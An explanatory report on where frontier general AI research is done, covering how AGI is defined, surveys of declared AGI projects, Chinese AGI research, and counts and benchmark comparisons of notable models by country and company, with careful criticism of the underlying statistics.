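# Where frontier general AI research is done, and why its breakthroughs are hard to track

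## What frontier general AI research is, and what "where" means

Frontier general AI research is the effort to build AI systems that can handle many kinds of intellectual work, at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A small number of companies do most of it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Universities in many countries write most of the papers. It is hard to tell where the next large advance will come from, partly because the companies decide what to publish and when. "Where" can also have more than one correct answer, because a company may have its head office in one country, its researchers in several and its chips in still others.

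### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. There is no agreed test for it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that would match the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a founder of the London company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The people who used the term in those years were a small group who thought mainstream AI had dropped its original ambition in favour of narrower problems. Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still updates, puts attendance at their 2006 workshop at around 40. The group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, because few others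 in the field shared its view.

Far more people use the term now, and they mean different things by it. OpenAI's charter uses it for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions, that a system can do many kinds of work and that it can do the work without a person directing every step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to economic value, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests, in ten equally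 weighted areas. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills, so having already learned many skills doesn't count by itself.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim under five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychometric profile, learning efficiency or level of capability, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions because there was too little evidence on whether machines were replacing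 workers. The individual verdicts deserve little weight today, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the variation between them is harder to dismiss.

The same thing happened in public in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. The launch materials contained no such formal claim. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a saturated score does not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and rule-bound in a way the world is not.

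Researchers disagreed too, largely about what "AGI" means. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written for *Scientific American* that month, George Musser separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defines AGI by generality, so he thinks it arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks it has not arrived, because in his view a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet first.

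### Frontier models as a stand-in

A study of AGI research therefore cannot begin from a list of projects that have produced AGI, because nobody agrees on which projects would be on it. It could begin from projects that declare AGI as their aim, but declaring an aim is easy and shows nothing about progress. The practical solution is to follow frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. People can at least test and compare these models once they are released.

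Frontier AI can be defined by capability or by the computing power used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group comes mostly from Chinese institutions, also defines it by capability, but includes the best specialised models. It expressly rejects any fixed threshold of size or computing power. California's legislature used a computing-power threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total, the training compute, includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

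The Californian rule is useful to lawmakers because a developer can work out before training begins whether the law will apply, and because it covers anyone who has started to train such a model, including one the public may never see. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated, so the department has to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by January 2027. Outsiders also struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold. Capability seems a better measure of who is ahead. A laboratory that matched its rivals with a tenth of the computing power would be more interesting than they are, but a compute threshold might exclude it.

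A related term is "notable model", which the research institute Epoch AI uses for models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. A notable model need not be a frontier model, since many citations are enough to qualify it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, bases its country and company counts on Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models and warns that the list is not a complete count.

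Wang would object to this whole procedure. He complains that the media and large companies have led people to equate AGI with large language models. In his own list of AGI projects, ChatGPT is a single entry beside Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, and ACT-R, a computer model of the mind built from psychology experiments. If one of those approaches turned out to be the right one, a tally of frontier models would miss it until somebody built a competitive system with it. We accept that blind spot in order to study something people can observe. Frontier models are still a reasonable stand-in because they are the systems people now argue about when they debate whether AGI has arrived.

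### Breakthroughs and their dates

A breakthrough is an idea, method or system that makes possible a clear jump in what AI can do or a clear drop in what it costs. There are at least three kinds. One is a new idea, such as the Transformer, the network design that underlies today's language models. Another is a new system, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI presented as a milestone in scaling up deep learning, an approach already in wide use. A third is the demonstration of a new ability, as when a model passes a test that every earlier model failed.

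The three can happen in different places. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) allow that the ideas behind large language models may have come from academic laboratories, while private firms are at the cutting edge. Historians could therefore disagree about who led the field in a given decade, depending on whether they count ideas or systems.

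Abilities are the hardest to pin down. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models can be compared on equal terms. Whether there was a breakthrough in September 2026, and whether it was in the model or in the software around it, depends on which score one uses.

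Each breakthrough also has three dates: when people inside the organisation know of it, when outsiders can learn of it, and when the field recognises that it matters. The disclosure lag is the time between the first two. The inside date is fairly definite for a system, since training finishes and somebody looks at the results. It is vague for an idea, because knowing might start with a researcher's hunch, a small experiment that works, or a larger one that confirms it months later. An ability may have no lag, because users can find it in a released model before the developer does.

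Recognition is vaguer still, since it depends on whose recognition one means. DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins was in the scientific literature by 2020, and the Nobel committee honoured it in 2024, but biologists hardly needed the committee to tell them it was useful. (The system was a specialised one and no step to AGI in itself. It only shows how the dates spread out.)

The distinction matters for any ranking that relies on publications. Suppose two laboratories make the same discovery in the same week, and one publishes at once while the other waits six months. Anyone who goes by publication dates will conclude that the second laboratory is six months behind.

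### Four answers to "where?"

A piece of AI research can be assigned to the country where the company has its headquarters, where the researchers work, where the chips run, or where the researchers trained. For Google DeepMind, these can be different countries. DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, which had developed in California. The merged company has an American owner but is still based in London. Its researchers work in Britain, the United States and several other countries, and they use Google's data centres, which are in several countries. Legg, a co-founder, is a New Zealander who took his doctorate in Switzerland.

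Statisticians need a rule for such cases. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author of the model's paper has an institution, so one model can count for two or more countries. In its tally by organisation, it counts DeepMind's work under Google. For 2025 it credits Google with 12 notable models and the United Kingdom, across all organisations, with one. If London staff worked on more than one of those 12, which seems very likely, Britain got less credit than the wording of the rule implies.

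Author lists suggest one reason it is hard to track where this research is done. The paper by Burnell and colleagues lists all thirteen authors under "Google DeepMind", with no city or country. Anyone entering such a paper in a database has to choose between London and California or look up each author. According to a note on the first page, some of them did the work while at the company, so they have presumably left.

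Which of the four answers is right depends on who is asking. A government that wants to regulate a laboratory needs to know where the company and its chips are. Someone trying to predict where new ideas will arise should care more about where the researchers work and talk to each other. An education ministry might fairly claim credit for researchers who left the country twenty years ago. Where the chips were made, as opposed to where they run, does little to distinguish laboratories, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading chips.

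### From universities to companies

The shift of AI research into industry began with researchers. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a study of North American publications in which 19% of all AI citations belonged to researchers who went into industry between 2000 and 2018. Jurowetzki (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found a growing net flow out of universities, especially from elite ones to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers were more likely to leave if their work had more impact or if they specialized in deep learning, the method behind today's models. Their citations rose after the move, then declined the longer they stayed. Jurowetzki takes this as a sign that knowledge was becoming private. It could also mean that people in companies write fewer papers because they are building products, and we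 can't tell which from citations alone. By the time *Towards Industrial Convergence* was published in 2025, the figure being quoted was that 70% of new doctorate-holders went straight into industry.

The cost of computing also pushed frontier research towards companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a project that ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, but used less than 1% of the computing power behind the largest industrial model. Universities could not afford to buy or rent so many chips, and often lacked engineers who could run them as one machine. The gap between universities and companies may be narrower in China.

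Openness declined later. *The De-democratization of AI* had already raised concerns in 2020, citing evidence that outsiders found industry's AI research harder to reproduce than academic research. That year, Stanford HAI still counted about as many notable models with released training code as with unreleased code. By 2023, most developers withheld their training code, and the gap has widened since. University researchers adapted by paying for access to models. GPT-4 became a standard point of comparison in language research, even though they could not inspect its inner workings.

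Chesterman and Loy use a more ceremonial marker, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared with David Baker. They describe the prize as going to research done and paid for inside a corporate laboratory. That fits Hassabis and Jumper, who won for predicting protein structures, but not Baker, of the University of Washington, who won for designing new proteins. By 2025 companies were producing over 90% of notable AI models.

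### What the evidence consists of

Outsiders can follow this research in several ways, each of which shows a different stage of the work. Before a company discloses a result, they can learn only from job moves and chips, neither of which reveals what the result is.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | "Where" it mostly concerns | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of declared projects | Stated aims and sponsors | Headquarters | Once a project declares itself |
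| Counts and tests of models | Systems that developers release or announce, and their scores | Headquarters or authors' employers | At disclosure |
| Papers and patents | Ideas that organisations choose to publish | Authors' workplaces | At disclosure; citations follow later |
| Careers | Where people studied and whom they work for | Workplaces and countries of training | Often before disclosure |
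| Chips and data centres | Capacity to train and run models | Sites of the chips | Often before disclosure |
| Disclosure audits | What companies reveal about their models, and what they leave out | Headquarters | After release |
| Histories of particular breakthroughs | Who knew what, and when | Any of the four | Years afterwards |

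## Surveys of declared AGI projects

The most obvious way to find out who is working on AGI is to look for everyone who claims to be. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, did this in 2017 and 2020. Both surveys are out of date, but they are now useful for testing the method, because we know which organisations went on to build the leading models and can check whether the surveys listed them.

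### How the surveys worked

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project. According to GCRI's summary, he used eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and keyword searches of the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search between June and September 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

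Both surveys used only openly published information, and the 2020 team searched mainly in English. The researchers recorded each project's type of institution, country, size and stated goals, whether it shared its code, whether it had military connections and how far it engaged with safety. They relied on explicit statements to identify goals, so they didn't classify most of the companies as seeking profit.

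A project counted as active if it had put out any update in the previous three years, even a blog post. The update did not have to show progress, because the research might be private. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because so many groups were using deep learning by 2020 that including them all would have dominated the list, and the main finding would have been that deep learning was popular.

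Thirty-two of the 72 projects were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. The total of 37 countries includes partner countries, and a single European consortium, the Human Brain Project, was present in 19 of them. The projects' leaders were in only 23 countries. Private companies ran or took part in 39 projects, universities 15 and government bodies three. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that such a programme might well be classified.

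### Why the count rose from 45 to 72

Most of the rise came from looking in more places. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-up companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. These new sources produced 26 of the 39 new projects. With the old methods alone, the survey would have listed 46 projects (13 new ones and 33 remaining from 2017), one more than Baum had found in 2017.

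The second survey also recounted the projects active in 2017, using information gathered since the first survey. It found 70, so the first survey had missed 25, over a third. On a like-for-like basis, the number of declared AGI projects had grown by two in three years. The count barely changed between the Transformer and GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, while the technology behind today's frontier models was being developed.

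The same correction reduces the apparent shift from universities to private companies. Baum's original 45 projects included 11 involving private companies and 20 involving universities, compared with 39 and 15 in 2020. The recount for 2017 gives 32 and 21, so the real shift is modest. Most of the companies counted in 2020 already existed when Baum did his search, but he had no systematic way of finding small start-ups. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the decline in academic projects mainly to project leaders moving to other work or retiring.

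Fitzgerald and colleagues call 72 a lower bound because some projects publish nothing, some publish in languages other than English, and some have not yet been announced. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no website until later, when their new websites gave earlier starting dates. From this, they inferred that about six more projects might be active but invisible in 2020. Even that estimate is probably low, since it is based on projects that eventually went public and leaves out any that failed quietly or are still secret.

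### What the lists caught and what they missed

The surveys identified two of the most important organisations early. Baum listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the three largest projects in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and few people outside the field had heard of it. Both were still among the four largest in 2020.

The other two in that top four were the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, both based in Lausanne. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had started both, and they shared a research strategy. Fitzgerald and colleagues included them because they treated a computer simulation of a brain as a form of AGI. Neither project has produced a frontier model. Fitzgerald and colleagues had used staff numbers as a rough guide to which projects might succeed, but warned that this could be misleading.

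The 2020 survey excluded Google Brain as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". Its appendix of projects considered noted that Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but that Google Brain concentrated on machine learning. Yet Google researchers, several of them at Google Brain, had published the Transformer in 2017.

Google Brain is not among the 45 projects in the 2017 edition either. The 2020 appendix marks its new entries with an asterisk and Google Brain has none, so Baum had apparently considered it for the 2017 edition too.

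The decision was reasonable under the survey's own rules, because Google Brain did not present itself as an AGI project. In September 2017, a few months after the Transformer paper, Google Research's *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research* (2017) described the team's work as advancing the theory of machine learning and putting it into products such as Translate and Maps. Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission* likewise listed broad research goals and products that used the results. Few people in 2017 would have called a paper on machine translation a step towards AGI. But a group can do work that turns out to matter for AGI without aiming at AGI, and a survey of aims will miss that work even when it is public.

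Fitzgerald and colleagues put Alibaba, Amazon and Apple in the same appendix because they found no indication of AGI projects at any of them. They described Alibaba's five AI laboratories as working on narrow problems such as speech and vision. Anthropic and DeepSeek had not yet been founded. So of the five companies that most readily come to mind today (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba), the 2020 list included only OpenAI and about half of Google's research.

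### Chinese research on general AI

An English-language search was likely to miss projects in China, and the researchers' reading of Chinese policy may have led them to miss more. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew of the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI but thought it was mainly about narrow AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the same plan as a declaration that China intends to build general AI.

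In a 2023 study, CSET examined whether Chinese scientists' research matched China's claim to be working towards AGI. The team listed a dozen topics on which AI fell short of human thinking or might learn from the brain, including memory, common sense and learning from a few examples. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers on these topics from 2018 to 2022. They used expert judgement, citations, downloads and the standing of the journal or funder to pick out the most promising papers, and followed up their authors. The selection excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars and drones, and left 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. CSET concluded that China's claim was genuine.

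That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as AGI research. Only 61 of the papers were about AGI itself. CSET included the rest because their subjects, which ranged from computer vision to emotion recognition, might contribute to it. A similar search of American or British papers would surely find hundreds as well, but the team did not make that comparison. They also did not concentrate on large language models, which turned out to be the main approach to AGI for Chinese companies too. CSET acknowledged that modelling human thought might not be the quickest way to AGI, and that countries tend not to publish strategic research.

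The study found Chinese AGI research to be most concentrated in Beijing, and credited five institutions there with 587 papers, 70% of the total. This share is almost certainly too high, because 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, and a paper with authors at two of them appears to be counted twice. There must be many such papers, since the institutions work closely together and some senior researchers hold posts at more than one.

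Beijing was still a sensible place to look, since Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, is based there. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, whose Zhejiang University came only fifth in CSET's ranking. The team had allowed for breakthroughs outside Beijing, but singled out Wuhan.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with state backing, is the clearest example of a declared AGI project in China. Its director, Zhu Songchun, previously ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. According to CSET's profile of the institute, he recruited about 30 leading scientists who had trained at American and British universities. He told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite. In 2022 the institute began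 hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

BIGAI chose not to build very large language models. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task", and the institute looks to neuroscience and cognitive science for ways to reach general intelligence without training on huge amounts of text. The 2020 survey doesn't include BIGAI, presumably because it was so new, but it would have fit well, with its public commitment to AGI, famous director and government money. It has not become one of China's leading developers of frontier models. That doesn't prove its approach wrong, since it deliberately avoided the dominant method. CSET wrote its profile in May 2023, and the institute may have changed course since.

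### Declared aims in 2026

No comparable survey seems to have appeared since 2020. Wang updated his overview of AGI research in February 2026, but he chose and organised its contents by his own judgement and did not attempt a systematic count. GCRI's survey would be hard to repeat because of its rule on deep learning. The rule kept the list short in 2020 because few deep-learning groups said they were trying to build AGI, but the largest ones now say they are.

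Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes how AGI went from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for leading laboratories, and says companies in the United States and China increasingly name it as their goal. The table compares how Fitzgerald and colleagues treated some of these companies with what the companies' leaders have said.

| Company | In the 2020 survey | Stated position on AGI |
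|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Included | Commits itself in its charter to trying to build AGI |
| Google | DeepMind included, Google Brain excluded | Google DeepMind describes AGI as where AI is ultimately heading |
| Meta, then Facebook | Included through one project, CommAI | Mark Zuckerberg has called general intelligence the company's long-term vision |
| Alibaba | Excluded for lack of any sign of an AGI project | Chief executive Eddie Wu has named AGI as an aim |
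| Zhipu AI | Not among the 72 | Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described AGI as the goal of its work on video generation |
| xAI | Founded later | Elon Musk has called building "a good AGI" its overarching goal |
| Anthropic | Founded later | Dario Amodei dislikes the term and talks about "powerful AI" |

Keep the Future Human, a campaign website, collected the statements in the last five rows, apparently in early 2025 and partly from press reports. The wording may have changed since, and a chief executive who is raising money has reasons to sound ambitious. Still, there is now enough evidence to include Alibaba in a list of AGI projects.

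A change in declared aims may not mean that the research has changed. Google DeepMind presents AGI as an eventual prospect, so the 2023 merger that formed it made Google Brain's staff part of a declared AGI project, whether or not their work changed.

Anthropic would be hard to classify under the 2020 criteria. A strict reading might exclude it because it works on deep learning and its chief executive avoids saying that he wants to build AGI, although many people would use that term for what he calls "powerful AI". Fitzgerald and colleagues did allow themselves some discretion, and ideally they would have used it to include the company.

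Several new laboratories are hard to assess for a different reason: they have released so little. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build what its name describes. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, refers to the company's "stealth mandate". Outsiders can mostly see only its finances and supplier deals, including a July 2026 partnership to install Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing systems.

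Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to install at least one gigawatt of the same systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The laboratory's first product, released in 2025, was a service for adapting other organisations' models. In March 2026, deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round. By October it had disclosed no computing contract of a stated size. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", a term LeCun prefers to AGI, so a keyword search for "AGI" could easily miss his company.

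These details come from working notes for FutureSearch's estimates of computing capacity, so they deserve less weight than the companies' own announcements. They also describe only money and equipment, so a laboratory with a billion dollars and no publications would have the same entry in a survey whether it had found something important or nothing yet.

Some of the new laboratories have goals that would not count as AGI. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, launched Discovery Loop with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company's declared purpose is to automate scientific research. Under the 2020 rules, that goal might put Dean's group in the appendix again.

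## Released models by country and company, and how they compare

A count of released models avoids the main weakness of a survey of aims because it includes companies for what they have built, so Alibaba and Google Brain qualify whether or not they talked about AGI. The yearly totals that Stanford HAI draws from Epoch AI's database are good enough to show that American institutions release the most notable models and Chinese institutions the second most, but too unstable for finer rankings. Comparisons of the models' quality have other problems.

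### How Epoch AI picks notable models

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the rules, starts with three conditions for entering the database at all. Reliable documents must show that the model exists, it must learn from data, and somebody must actually have trained it. Staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
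- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which people compare models)
- historical importance of a similar order
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it matters as much as the others

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

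A model released last year has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, so most new models presumably qualify on cost, users or performance. The cost and user tests favour companies with money and customers. The cost threshold also rises as frontier models get more expensive. Once somebody has spent $500 million on a model, later ones need to cost $5 million to qualify that way. The citation threshold matters more for older models, and Epoch AI is inconsistent about it, giving 1,000 in a shorter description of the same data.

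When a company releases several versions of a model, staff prefer to list the one that used the most computing power, but they can also list others that are notable in their own right. A company's total therefore depends partly on how often it releases a model under a new name. In 2025 OpenAI released o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, among others. A laboratory that spent the same year on one large model might have done equally good research but would have only one model counted.

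By June 2026 the database held 3,545 models, notable or not. Epoch AI considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018. Staff follow the news, company announcements and benchmark results, and try to add models as prominent as GPT-4 within days. Less prominent models can take months, so a total taken soon after the year ends may be incomplete.

### The 2025 counts and their revision

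Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, originally credited the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven.

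These numbers have since changed. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter and the current version of its full report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), now give 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones.

| Notable models in 2025 | Original count | Revised count |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Epoch AI data | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
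| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, UK, Hong Kong | 1 each | 1 each |
| Singapore | Not listed | 1 |
| All models | 95 | 102 |
| Companies alone | 87 | 93 |
| Universities alone | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 20 |
| Google | 12 | 14 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 |

The footnotes show that Stanford HAI replaced one copy of the database with another ten weeks newer, but they don't explain why the totals changed so much. A change of rules seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists no new criteria between the two dates. Late additions must account for some of the change, but they can't account for all of it, because the database gained only seven models for 2025 while the country totals shown rose by 18. Those seven models would have to average more than two and a half countries each, and few models come from that many.

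The original totals add up to 89 for 95 models, although double counting should push the sum above the number of models. At least six models therefore had no country in the chart. The revised totals add up to 107 for 102 models, as expected with some double counting. Epoch AI's staff had most likely left the country blank for some recent models in February and filled it in by April.

The revision hardly affects the comparison between the United States and China, with about 1.7 American models for every Chinese one in both counts. But it raised South Korea's total by 60% and reversed the overall trend. The original count showed a fall from 98 notable models in 2024 to 95 in 2025. The revised count shows a rise to 102, but the report's text still refers to fewer releases than the year before.

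Comparisons between editions are even less reliable. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) listed 40 American models, 15 Chinese and three European for 2024. The first figures published for 2025 were 50 American and 30 Chinese, which suggests growth in both countries. But the 2026 edition, which has a fuller list for 2024, reports a decline in every major region. Some of the 98 models now listed for 2024 will have come from other countries, but most of the increase from 58 is probably due to late additions.

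Ratios within a single edition are safer because delays affect every country in it to some extent. For 2023, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) counted 61 American models and 15 Chinese, or about four to one. The ratio was 2.7 to one in the first figures for 2024 and 1.7 to one in those for 2025. Better coverage of Chinese companies might explain part of this narrowing, but the narrowing is much larger than any change the 2026 revision made to the ratio.

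Britain's count can depend heavily on how DeepMind is labelled. In the revision, Google's total, which includes DeepMind, rose to 14 while the United Kingdom's stayed at one. Epoch AI has changed how it labels DeepMind. It listed Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom in a comparison with data up to December 2025, but under the United States alone in a table from May 2026. Anyone counting British models from the two tables would find that Britain had lost one of the best in the world, purely because of the change in labelling.

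### The leading developers

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of every other country. The table below lists the main developers in both countries and the best known elsewhere. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). If a developer releases open weights, others can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves, sometimes with restrictions on commercial use.

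| Developer | Headquarters | Recent model or series | Form of release | Notable models in 2025, revised count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Closed; has also released a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b | 20 |
| Google | United States, with DeepMind in London | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Closed; its Gemma models are open | 14 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Closed | 7 |
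| xAI | United States | Grok 4 (July 2025) and later versions | Closed | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed; its earlier Llama models are open | 4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus (April 2026) | Closed; many other Qwen models are open | 11 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Open weights | 4 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open weights | 3 |
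| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open weights | 3 |
| ByteDance | China | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (early 2026) | Closed | 3 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) and later versions | Closed; other Mistral models are open | At most 1 |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Exaone series | Open weights | 4 |
| Cohere | Canada | Command series | Open weights for non-commercial use | At most 1 |
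| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon series | Open weights | None listed |

Companies replace their models every few months, and several of these already have successors. The order of the rows is not a ranking.

American developers more often keep their models closed and Chinese developers more often release them openly, but both countries have exceptions. Meta was the best-known American supporter of open weights until it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alibaba gives away many of its models and sells access to others. ByteDance keeps its best model closed. Across all countries, the most common form of release in 2025 was through an API only, which developers chose for 47 of the year's 102 notable models. Open weights without restrictions were the second most common.

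The number of notable models a company releases is a poor measure of their quality. Anthropic had seven in 2025, about a third of OpenAI's total, but its Claude Opus 4.6 led the best-known public ranking in March 2026. There are few competitors outside the two leading countries. LG developed four of South Korea's eight models in the revised count, and all of Europe had two in 2025.

### What a 2.7% lead means

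Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7%, with 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena. On this website, people type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess players' Elo ratings.

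On an Elo scale, only differences between scores have a meaning. If two models are *d* points apart, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated one is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a 39-point lead, Claude would win about 56% of decisive votes against ByteDance's model. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, which corresponds to a 73% win rate.

The percentage means almost nothing because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point American lead by a score of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. In the same chapter, the lead of closed models over open ones is 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, probably because somebody divided the same 49 points once by the higher score and once by the lower.

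A 56% share of votes suggests that ordinary users would often struggle to tell the two models apart. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was larger than the gap between OpenAI and ByteDance. But most people's requests don't test the limits of what models can do. Two models can write equally good letters even when only one can fix a fault in a large program, and a visitor who only wanted a letter would not see that difference.

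Stanford HAI also reports that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, but the scores it gives don't show this. In one passage it describes DeepSeek as matching and briefly surpassing the American models, while in another it puts DeepSeek-R1 slightly behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, with 1,400 points to 1,405. Chinese models may have led on dates for which the chapter gives no scores.

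### Turning points into months

Estimates of how many months one model lags behind another usually come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

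To convert a gap into time, one divides it by the speed of the frontier:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year.

If the best models gain 15 points a year, a model five points behind is four months behind. Epoch AI more recently estimated the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the same gap 4.3 months.

By this index, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a smallest gap of four months and a largest of 14. (Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score in that comparison, is the model that the same table also lists as British.)

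Converting a gap in points into months is difficult because scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and two models seldom have exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, describes three methods. One can match the follower to the frontier model that scores just below it, match it to the one that scores just above it, or compare smooth trend lines drawn through each group. scaling01 prefers trend lines because the other methods over- or underestimate the gap.

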